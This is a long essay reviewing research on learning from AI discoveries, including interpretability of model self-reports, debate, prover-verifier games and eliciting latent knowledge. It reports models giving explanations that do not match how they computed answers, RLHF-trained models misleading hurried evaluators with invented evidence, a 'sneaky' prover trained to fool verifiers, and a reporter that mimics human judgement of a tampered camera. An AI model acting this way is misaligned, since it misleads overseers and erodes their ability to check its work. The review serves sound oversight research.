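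People have successfully learned a concept from an AI if they can predict how the AI applies it to new cases. For example, the concept might be whether the machine classifies a chess position as suitable for a certain plan. The learner answers yes or no for positions that did not come up in the conversation, and the score is the proportion of answers that match the machine's. The same test works for other concepts, such as whether a model will refuse a request or rate an answer highly. If the machine's answers are unavailable, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring something the concept should help with, such as the learner's chess rating.

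This is close to Muggleton and colleagues' definition of comprehensibility. A score means little without a comparison group. If the plan suits eight positions in ten, a player who always answers yes will score 80% without learning anything. A player might also learn to spot the positions that suit a plan without knowing how to carry it out.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the conversational approach has drawbacks. A conversation may miss some important behaviour, so it is less complete than a thorough examination of the network. It also depends on a cooperative model, and they recommend other methods for safety-critical work with models that might deceive people. Results are hard to reproduce because conversations differ even when the learners attended the same school and work on the same project. Since the learner's replies are part of the method, researchers can't easily improve it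 without recruiting people each time.

They suggest that language models could play the learner in early tests to save time and money. The "lack" result is a good reason to be careful, because a simulated learner might pass a test after a lesson that would mean nothing to a person. They also suggest that the teaching model write a summary at the end of each conversation, so that other people can check what it taught.

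The paper is a proposal and reports no trial with learners. The proposal also depends on the tutor being able to put its own knowledge into words. Kim and colleagues concede that models have little insight into why they perform well on some tasks and badly on others, but hope that a person's questions might help, as a friend's questions can help someone notice their own habits.

### Can a model report how it reached an answer?

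Researchers can compare a model's account of its reasoning with what happens inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a comparison for the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. The researchers traced two parallel paths inside the model. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

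When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had solved an addition problem, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but separately learned to do them internally, without explanations to imitate. If so, there is no reason to expect its explanation to match the method it used.

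The tracing tools capture only part of what happens in the network, even for short prompts, so they can't completely rule out that Claude also did some carrying. But Claude's answer left out the two paths that the researchers found. In another test, with the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched its internal ones, so such reports aren't always wrong. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) also discusses the addition example and concludes that models can sometimes report their intermediate steps, but not consistently across tasks.

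A larger study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), tried to find out which internal states a model can report. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later on. They did this by calculating

*J* = average of ∂**h**(final layer) / ∂**h**(earlier layer),

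where **h** is the list of activations in a layer. The fraction measures how much a small change in an earlier layer alters the final one, from which the model chooses its next word. The average covers a thousand texts, so it picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, whatever a particular text happens to call for.

To test these patterns, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby" and changed nothing else, Claude named rugby. This shows that the pattern helped produce Claude's answer.

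The researchers then split the internal activity for various concepts into the part made up of such patterns and the remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in that activity. Yet swapping only that part put the substitute concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. Most of what the network represents about a concept therefore contributes little to reporting it.

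The model uses a lot of information without these patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, describes a test with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. People's tacit knowledge works in much the same way.

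Removing the strongest of these patterns left Claude able to write fluently and find facts in a passage, but almost eliminated its ability to reason in several steps. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from such a system, because a model that reaches a discovery through a chain of reasoning probably passes through states it can report. That may not be true when the discovery rests on trained judgement, like a Go program's assessment that a position is good.

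The right question can also help. In one test, Claude correctly supplied the next word of a passage where only an adjective would fit, but the pattern for "adjective" was not among the strongest until the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. The model had already been using the information, and the question brought it into a form that could be reported. But as the example of the sum shows, a question can just as well draw out a standard explanation that has little to do with the model's method.

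The technique finds only patterns linked to an entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and this is its main limitation for conveying knowledge that only machines have. Anthropic reports that when Claude read the raw letters of a protein sequence, the patterns indicated the protein's biological function. Biologists have words for such functions, but a concept that nobody has named would at best appear as an odd mixture of familiar words, and people might not recognise it as new. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model that anyone can download.

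### Explaining the answer without explaining the machine

Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was inaccurate, but it is a good explanation of why the answer is 95. The ones add up to 15 and the tens to 80, which makes 95, and a child who follows this can add any other pair of numbers. An accurate report would have taught the child less. The child would learn that the total is near 92 and ends in 5, but not where the estimate came from, and a child who guessed 88 instead would get 85.

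Human discoveries can also be explained without knowing how the discoverer arrived at them. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because it accounts for how benzene behaves, and they could have explained it just as well without knowing about the daydream. Similarly, the mathematicians' proof in the knot study explains why the theorem is true, so nobody needed to know how the network combined its inputs.

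How a machine reached its answer matters more when people have no other way to check the answer. Suppose a program predicts from X-rays which patients have pneumonia, but relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on every image. It may be right for most patients at that hospital and useless elsewhere. Doctors who knew how it worked would stop trusting it. When Lean has checked a proof, knowing how the AI system found it gives mathematicians no further reason to believe the theorem, though it might still help them look for other proofs.

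An explanation doesn't have to describe the discovery, so it can come from a different system than the one that made it. Carter calls for AI systems built to explain findings rather than make them, as a "translation layer" between machine science and human science. Such a system could be weaker than the discoverer but better at teaching, which may help if very strong systems turn out to be poor teachers for people. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof is a step in this direction.

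But the explainer would have to find the reasons itself, which could be as hard as making the discovery. Its explanation would also need to be checked separately, since a correct result can come with a wrong explanation.

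## Can a weaker judge tell a sound explanation from a convincing false one?

People need to check an AI system's explanation of its discovery, but they may know much less than the system does. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to run a city's water treatment, and the plan is too complicated for the engineers to evaluate directly. They ask the system what the plan will do and decide based on its answer. If the answer is wrong but convincing, they may approve a plan they would otherwise have rejected.

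A transfer test helps less here than in chess, because somebody has to know the right answers to the new problems, and the engineers have only one water supply to experiment on. Telling sound explanations from convincing false ones is a central problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Developers use people's judgements to train AI systems, so a judge who accepts a bad explanation rewards the system for giving it.

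### Fluent explanations and false confidence

People often overestimate how well they understand something. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After the participants wrote down, step by step, how the devices work, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who only reads a machine's explanation never has to write one, so they may well keep overestimating how well they understand it.

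Readers also treat good writing as evidence of good thinking. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. An AI system can write like a competent mathematician even when its argument is wrong.

AI systems also rarely warn the reader when a solution is wrong. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions by language models and found only 114 that included a statement that the model could not solve the problem. OpenAI's o3 produced all but five of these. According to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), human graders accepted 43% of the proofs in the whole collection.

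Research problems show the same pattern. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a test called First Proof, for which mathematicians supplied ten questions from their own unpublished work. The best available systems failed on nearly all of them but wrote long, well-typeset proofs. Graders for *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that models cited invented papers and described constructions that cannot exist.

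Newer systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so the failure rates go out of date quickly. But greater ability does not remove the problem. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which has since added newer models, question authors found logical errors in 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and judged that about 60% of GPT-5.4's attempts contained something useful to an expert. Such answers may be too useful to discard, but a reader can't trust them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (October 2026) reported that GPT models had proposed resolutions for 125 of 200 conjectures from recent papers. It warned against counting these as solved problems, partly because some counterexamples may only exploit bad wording in a conjecture.

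### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. This procedure doesn't discourage the kinds of mistakes that people overlook, and if a confident tone makes people overlook more mistakes, it encourages a confident tone.

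*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after such training. Afterwards, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements also became more common.

Higher ratings and more misleading language don't prove that people believe more falsehoods. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether they do. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct.

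| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent about as long on each answer as before, and the models had hardly become more accurate. The evaluators' comments suggested that the trained model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments more consistent.

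In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later inspected the training code and found serious problems. The code cut the stories short, so in about 86% to 88% of cases the language model received too little of the story to work out the answer. The reward model received none of it and could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

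When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the warning sign they were looking for disappeared. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They say Wen's team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, because human judges often lack information too. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it happens in practice.

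The criticism seems right about ordinary training, where developers would try to supply the missing text. But a reward model that cannot check an answer is a fair stand-in for a person who cannot check one, and training against it did produce arguments that misled people. The experiment is less informative about a system that knows more than its judge, because the language model usually lacked the relevant part of the story too, and so could not have learned to tell the truth instead.

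### Learning from someone you don't trust

A judge with limited ability can sometimes get reliable information from an expert who may be lying. Suppose a wine taster claims that two wines are different, but they taste identical to the judge. While the taster isn't looking, the judge tosses a coin to choose a bottle and pours a glass. The judge then asks the taster which wine it is.

A taster who can tell the wines apart will always answer correctly. If the wines are identical, even the best taster can only guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right each time. Twenty correct guesses in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. The judge can therefore become almost certain that the wines differ without trusting the taster.

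Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an **interactive proof** between a stronger party, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. A good procedure needs completeness, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, meaning a dishonest prover is very unlikely to convince the verifier of a false one. The random questions matter because the prover can't prepare answers to them in advance.

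After twenty glasses, the judge has reason to believe the taster's claim, but still doesn't know how the wines differ and couldn't identify either one. The test also requires a question whose answer the judge knows and the taster doesn't. For most plans and discoveries, nobody has such a question ready.

### Debate along one line

A rival expert can also supply good questions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

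A small game shows how this helps. Suppose White makes a move, Black has two possible replies, and White then has two possible moves that end the game:

| Black's reply | White's last move | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Up | Win |
| Left | Down | Loss |
| Right | Up | Loss |
| Right | Down | Win |

Alice claims that White's first move wins, and Bob denies it. Bob replies with right, which he considers his strongest move. Alice answers with down, and the judge sees that White has won. The judge doesn't need to look at the other three lines, because Bob would have picked left if that had given him a better chance.

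If the last row were a loss for White, Alice's claim would be false. Bob could refute it by replying right, because White would then lose whichever move Alice chose. But if he mistakenly replied left, Alice would win the debate with a false claim. A single line of play can therefore replace the whole tree only when the debaters choose their moves well.

The advantage grows with the size of the tree. A game with 40 turns and two choices per turn has about a trillion lines, but a debate still shows only one line of 40 moves. In symbols, the debate settles whether

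∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

holds, which means that Alice has a statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* decides question *q* in her favour. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. A judge who only checks one expert's written answer is thought to be limited to a much smaller class.

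The method also works for some questions that are not games. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice says there are 26, with 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 upwards. Bob knows that the upper half has only ten, so he disputes that figure. Alice has to divide the disputed range again, and each time Bob chooses the half with the extra prime. After six or seven divisions, she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. To reject her answer, the judge only has to add a few numbers and check that 91 is 7 times 13.

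In the game, the judge has learned that White's first move wins, and that White should play down if the opponent replies right. If the opponent replies left instead, the judge will not know what to do. So the judge has only part of the reason the move wins. The full reason is still the whole tree, unless somebody finds a general idea that makes most of the tree unnecessary. Neither debater has any incentive to find one, whereas a tutor would.

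Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They tested this on a simple task in which a program had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. It got 59.4% right with six random pixels and 88.9% with six picked by the debaters. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but not invent them, whereas in real arguments a debater can also misstate the facts.

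Evidence from human judges is mixed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which debate did not make hurried judges more accurate and two later ones with better results. Most of these studies used questions about a story that only the debaters had read, so a debater could settle a point by quoting the story. Quoting would not help a judge who had the text but could not follow it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also concedes that few real problems come in the form of a two-player game.

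### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob could refute Alice's count of the primes because he knew which half was wrong. But sometimes an expert knows that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found that the dishonest side could often exploit this. They call it the **obfuscated arguments problem**.

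For example, a calculation can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. More refined tests of this kind can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, although nobody knows a practical way to factor many such numbers.

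Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. If the number is actually the product of two large primes, exactly one of these statements is false. Bob knows from a primality test that one is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which. Even if the judge could check a thousand ranges at random, they would have a 99.9% chance of missing the false statement.

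In this case, Bob could probably persuade the judge to trust the test instead, as Barnes and Christiano acknowledge. Their physics debates offered no such simple alternative. Honest arguments were also long, and one error could ruin them too. One side would say that a flaw was unlikely and the other that there was probably one somewhere, so the judge could not tell an honest argument from a dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely only on arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few.

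This excludes much of experts' tacit knowledge, such as a doctor's ability to recognize a rash by sight, because they can't turn it into an argument that a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even if an AI system's own reasoning is short, the version that a person can judge may be too long for the system to produce.

### Asking for probabilities

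One way to avoid the problem is to require a complete written argument before the debate begins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the honest side can then win with limited computing power. But the argument has to be detailed enough for a person to judge every step, which makes it long, and debate was supposed to avoid long arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the debate short but change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, instead of having to point to a false one. Alice then has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low.

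Suppose Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one of her ten statements is false, but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. If the statement turns out to be true, she scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it is false, she scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is either, her average score is

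0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0.

Alice no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw from everyone. The rules also reward her at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate of whether the original claim is true, which a false answer usually won't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can find estimates good enough to stop her from gaining on average. The computing power he needs grows more than eightfold with each extra statement in a round, so Alice has to divide her claim into only a few parts at a time.

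An honest Alice has a new problem, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on many true statements. She can still win if her argument is **stable**, which means that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least ten of the 40 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of that is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together. But if an argument has 60 steps that must all be correct, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 60% doubt about the conclusion.

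Long mathematical proofs are of the second kind. If every step is essential, this sort of debate saves little or nothing compared with checking the whole argument, which a computer can do for a proof written in Lean. The method suits questions with many separate pieces of evidence, such as whether a drug works. To avoid accepting false arguments, the procedure also rejects honest ones that are not stable, so people would sometimes lose a true discovery.

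The guarantee is mathematical, and nobody yet knows how closely trained systems would follow the strategies it describes. The July 2026 version fixes an error that three of the six authors found in the main theorem of an earlier version.

### Training for solutions that people can check

In a debate, the judge has to work out the truth from two opponents' arguments. Kirchner and colleagues instead tried to make a single system's solutions easier to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers to study **legibility**, which is how easily a person can follow and check a piece of reasoning.

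In one experiment, rewarding a language model only for correct final answers made it much more accurate. But the model started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

Their alternative is a game between a large prover and a small verifier, both of them language models:

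1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training examples, train a new verifier on them and repeat the process.

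Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

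The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to notice, although Kirchner and colleagues describe that part of the human study as potentially flawed. If the finding holds, a small verifier misses some of the same mistakes as a hurried person, which would explain why training against the verifier also helps people.

The results also depended on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. The method worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it used a ten-thousandth, the later training became unstable. When it used an equal amount, the prover did well but its solutions were hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself. They also say poorly chosen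 training settings might be the cause.

The problems were easy, and the training needed an answer key, which nobody has for a new discovery. People also only had to judge whether a solution was correct. They might have learned something from the clearer solutions, but the study did not test this. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate solution for the reader.

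Researchers now often use language models to judge such solutions. *The Mathematician's Assistant* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged proofs correctly 85.4% of the time, compared with 90.4% for people, but that models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* likewise cautions that the model that solved its conjectures and the one that reviewed the solutions may share mistakes, so a review by a similarly trained model is weaker evidence that a solution is correct.

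### Saying what a person would believe

All these methods evaluate what a system says. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report what it knows when nobody can check the report. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, and a video can look good because somebody has tampered with the camera.

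To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense account for the tampering. So the researchers imagine adding a reporter, a part that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters could give perfect answers in training.

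A **direct translator** infers the answer from the system's internal picture of the vault and puts it into human terms. A **human simulator** predicts what a person would conclude from the video and outputs that prediction. The table compares them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | Still there | Still there |
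| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | Gone | Still there |

Only the last case separates them, and people can't use it for training because they would give the wrong answer. If they included it by accident, training would favour the human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer.

A human simulator also could not teach people new ideas. It could explain a chess move in terms a grandmaster would find natural, but it would only say what the grandmaster would have concluded from the same evidence. That familiarity might make the explanation feel especially clear. Claude's inaccurate account of how it added two numbers also described a method that people already knew.

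More cameras would help with the vault, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people always having enough of them. They considered many ways to change the training to favour the direct translator, and for each one they found a possible situation in which it might fail. They were still optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress or understand clearly why the problem was hard. *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to suggest solutions and acknowledged that nobody at the centre knew how to obtain direct translation.

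One entry described in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out the pure human simulator but would not guarantee honesty, because answers can vary with the hidden facts and still be false. The contest produced several partial ideas of this kind but no accepted solution for the worst case.

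A more practical approach is to look for signs of falsehood in the network's activations. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had been almost perfect at recognising when a model with deliberately planted bad behaviour was writing flawed programs. On their own models, it did little better than chance. This may be due as much to the models as to the probe. A probe of this kind can detect a wrong answer only if the model's activations encode that it is wrong, and a model that had seen just part of a problem might not have encoded this.

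## Is there knowledge that no human could understand?

People might fail to understand an AI system's discovery even if the system explained honestly, exactly and with endless patience why it holds. Philosophers argued about this possibility long before machines made discoveries. Some think people can understand anything that any mind can, while others think human minds have permanent limits, as other animals' minds do.

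The dispute is easy to muddle because "beyond human understanding" can mean several things:

- People could never form one of the concepts that the explanation uses.
- People could form every concept but could not hold enough of the explanation in mind to follow it.
- People could follow the explanation but would never find it by themselves.

Once a machine has found an explanation, people don't have to find it themselves, but they still have to understand it. If it is too long to hold in mind, notebooks, computers and colleagues can help. But if people can't form a concept it depends on, even the best teacher couldn't help them understand it.

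### Deutsch's case for unlimited understanding

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes the main passage. Deutsch is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. His argument runs roughly as follows:

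1. Everything in nature has an explanation.
2. People can create and hold any explanation, given enough time and memory.
3. Computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a brain or an ordinary computer can carry out any computation that another machine can.
4. So a superior mind could differ from a human one only in speed and memory.
5. People can extend both with tools such as paper and computers.
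6. So people can understand anything that any mind can understand.

Deutsch thinks a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary, according to *Book Review*, a summary of his book. The Greek myth that winter comes when the goddess Persephone goes down to the underworld would work just as well with a different goddess. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because it also explains why Australia has summer while Greece has winter.

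The claim that computation is universal is the most secure part of the argument, but it doesn't show that a person who carries out a computation would understand the result. Suppose a neural network with 50 million weights rates chess positions. A person could work out its rating of one position by hand, with at least one multiplication for each weight. At ten seconds per multiplication and 2,000 working hours a year, this would take about 69 years. A computer would finish almost immediately, but with either method the person would end up with a number, such as a 63% chance of winning, and no idea what was good about the position.

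Similarly, a participant in the online discussion argues that a kindergartner could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic correctly, but would not know what the exercise was for and could not reconstruct the rules after forgetting them. Carrying out a computation is therefore not enough for understanding.

Deutsch treats the ability to explain anything as a further kind of universality, beyond that of computers. The universality of computers therefore can't establish that people can understand any explanation, which is the claim that Rees and others dispute. Deutsch tentatively assumes that humans acquired the ability to explain anything in a single jump, and he guesses that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer of the same kind as a person.

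Deutsch's main defence of that claim is that denying it is an appeal to the supernatural. If people accept a realm that only superhumans can explain, he says, they might as well have kept the myth of Persephone as their explanation of the seasons. This doesn't seem to follow, since rats can't understand prime numbers and yet there is nothing supernatural about them. His point is better taken as advice about method. "It is beyond us" would fit any unsolved problem equally well, so by his own standard it is a poor explanation of why a problem remains unsolved.

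### Four arguments for permanent limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans can't understand how the brain produces consciousness. He has no doubt that some natural property of the brain, which he calls *P*, accounts for consciousness, but he thinks people can't form a concept of it. He calls this **cognitive closure**: a mind is closed to a property or theory that its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp.

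McGinn argues that people can't discover *P* through introspection, perception or inference. Introspection shows what pain is like but not how it depends on the brain. When people study the brain, their senses present things arranged in space, and he thinks no spatial arrangement would let them understand how the brain is conscious. Scientists also infer things they can't perceive, but McGinn argues that they do this by extending what they do perceive, as when they think of a molecule as a very small object. They need only more physical properties to explain physical observations, so they would never have a reason to introduce *P*.

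If McGinn is right, a superior mind could differ from a human one in more than speed and memory. He says that even if people's descendants had much larger brains, they still could not solve the mind-body problem as long as they formed their concepts of the brain and the mind through perception and introspection.

He leaves open whether any other kind of mind could solve the problem. Such a mind might have to think about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. If no possible mind can solve it, no AI system will ever have a solution to explain.

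McGinn's argument has two serious weaknesses. Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn’s Mysterianism*, contends that McGinn's reasons for thinking people can't find a natural solution are incompatible with there being one. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out that to be sure of closure, McGinn would have to know the nature of consciousness, the make-up of the human mind and why the two don't match, but on his own view people can't know the first. Even if the argument succeeds, it depends on special features of consciousness, so it gives no reason to expect closure in chess, biology or mathematics.

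The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that some questions are beyond human understanding. He calls these "mysteries", to distinguish them from "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he calls it a truism that mysteries exist. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that genes limit what minds can understand in the same way. Rats can't learn a maze in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers, no matter how much they are trained, because they lack the concept of a prime number.

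Chomsky's main historical example is Newton's theory of gravity, rather than a concept that people can't form. Galileo and his contemporaries thought they understood something only if they could picture it as a machine whose parts push on each other. In Newton's theory, gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Physicists kept the theory anyway and, as Chomsky sees it, quietly lowered their goal from understanding the world to having intelligible theories about it.

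People formed the concept of gravity, and they could state the theory, apply it and build on it. They lacked only the kind of picture they had hoped for. If some machine discoveries are like this, people may understand them without ever feeling that they make sense in familiar terms.

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor uses "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's built-in structure limits which problems people can solve, and therefore what they can know. Boudry and colleagues report his reasoning that any finite mind has a structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think". His argument applies equally to AI systems, which would also have limits, though perhaps different ones.

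Having a structure doesn't show how tight the limits are, though. A mechanical adding machine can only add, while a modern computer can run any program that fits in its memory, yet both have a fixed structure. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animals may be like the adding machine and people more like the computer. Deutsch's argument left open whether that comparison holds for understanding as well as for calculation.

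In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel writes that people with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand the general theory of relativity, and he imagines a whole species like this. Its members would have a language and know a great deal, but there would be concepts they could never form, even with a teacher. If nobody more capable existed, they might never find out that these concepts existed. Nagel thinks people are probably in a similar position.

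His example makes such a limit easy to imagine, but it isn't evidence that humans have one, because it assumes the limit is permanent. Ordinary nine-year-olds can't follow relativity either, but some of them understand it as adults.

### Are people to machines as animals are to people?

Both sides of the dispute use the comparison with animals. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, on the grounds that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That is true, but people have learned a lot about black holes, so the purpose brains evolved for is a poor guide to what they can do.

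Language and writing also make a large difference. A chimpanzee can't ask about what it doesn't understand or write down what it learns for later generations. People can spend centuries working out an idea and then teach it to a student in a term. A baby born in 1500 could presumably have learned nuclear physics if it had grown up today, since human brains have hardly changed. An ordinary education can therefore cover five hundred years of discoveries, at least when humans made them.

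Still, a mind that can state a problem in language may be unable to grasp the solution. McGinn describes a mind that can form only ideas copied from its sense impressions. It could see ice melt and wonder why, but it would stay puzzled because it could never think of molecules, which are too small to see.

Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial scientists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and so would never understand curved space or quantum physics. They would have been wrong, because humans came to understand both without any significant change in their biology. In the earlier paper *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) likewise objects that people often jump from the fact that biology constrains science to the conclusion that we can never understand some things.

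The story is a good warning against confident pessimism, but the historical record is biased towards optimism. It includes the strange ideas that people eventually managed to form, but would contain no trace of any that nobody could form.

### What tools add to a mind

Boudry and colleagues' central distinction is between having an accurate theory of something and being able to grasp it intuitively. They give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. A cube can be built from two squares by joining each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. Together, the squares have eight corners and eight edges, and the joins add four edges, so a cube has eight corners and 12 edges. Joining two cubes in the same way gives a tesseract, which has 16 corners and 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

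Anyone who follows this has learned something true about a shape they probably can't picture. They can also go on to five dimensions, where joining two tesseracts gives a shape with 32 corners and 80 edges. By most standards, they understand why those numbers are right. Being unable to picture something is therefore weak evidence that it is beyond human understanding, and much of the bafflement that McGinn and Chomsky describe may be an inability to picture things.

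Intuition can also improve with practice. Students of quantum mechanics begin by trusting the mathematics, but according to Boudry and colleagues, experts often know roughly what result to expect before they calculate it. Analogies also help, and one can build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had earlier explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it never lands. Teachers later replace such analogies with better ones. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect the limits of understanding to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort, rather than a wall.

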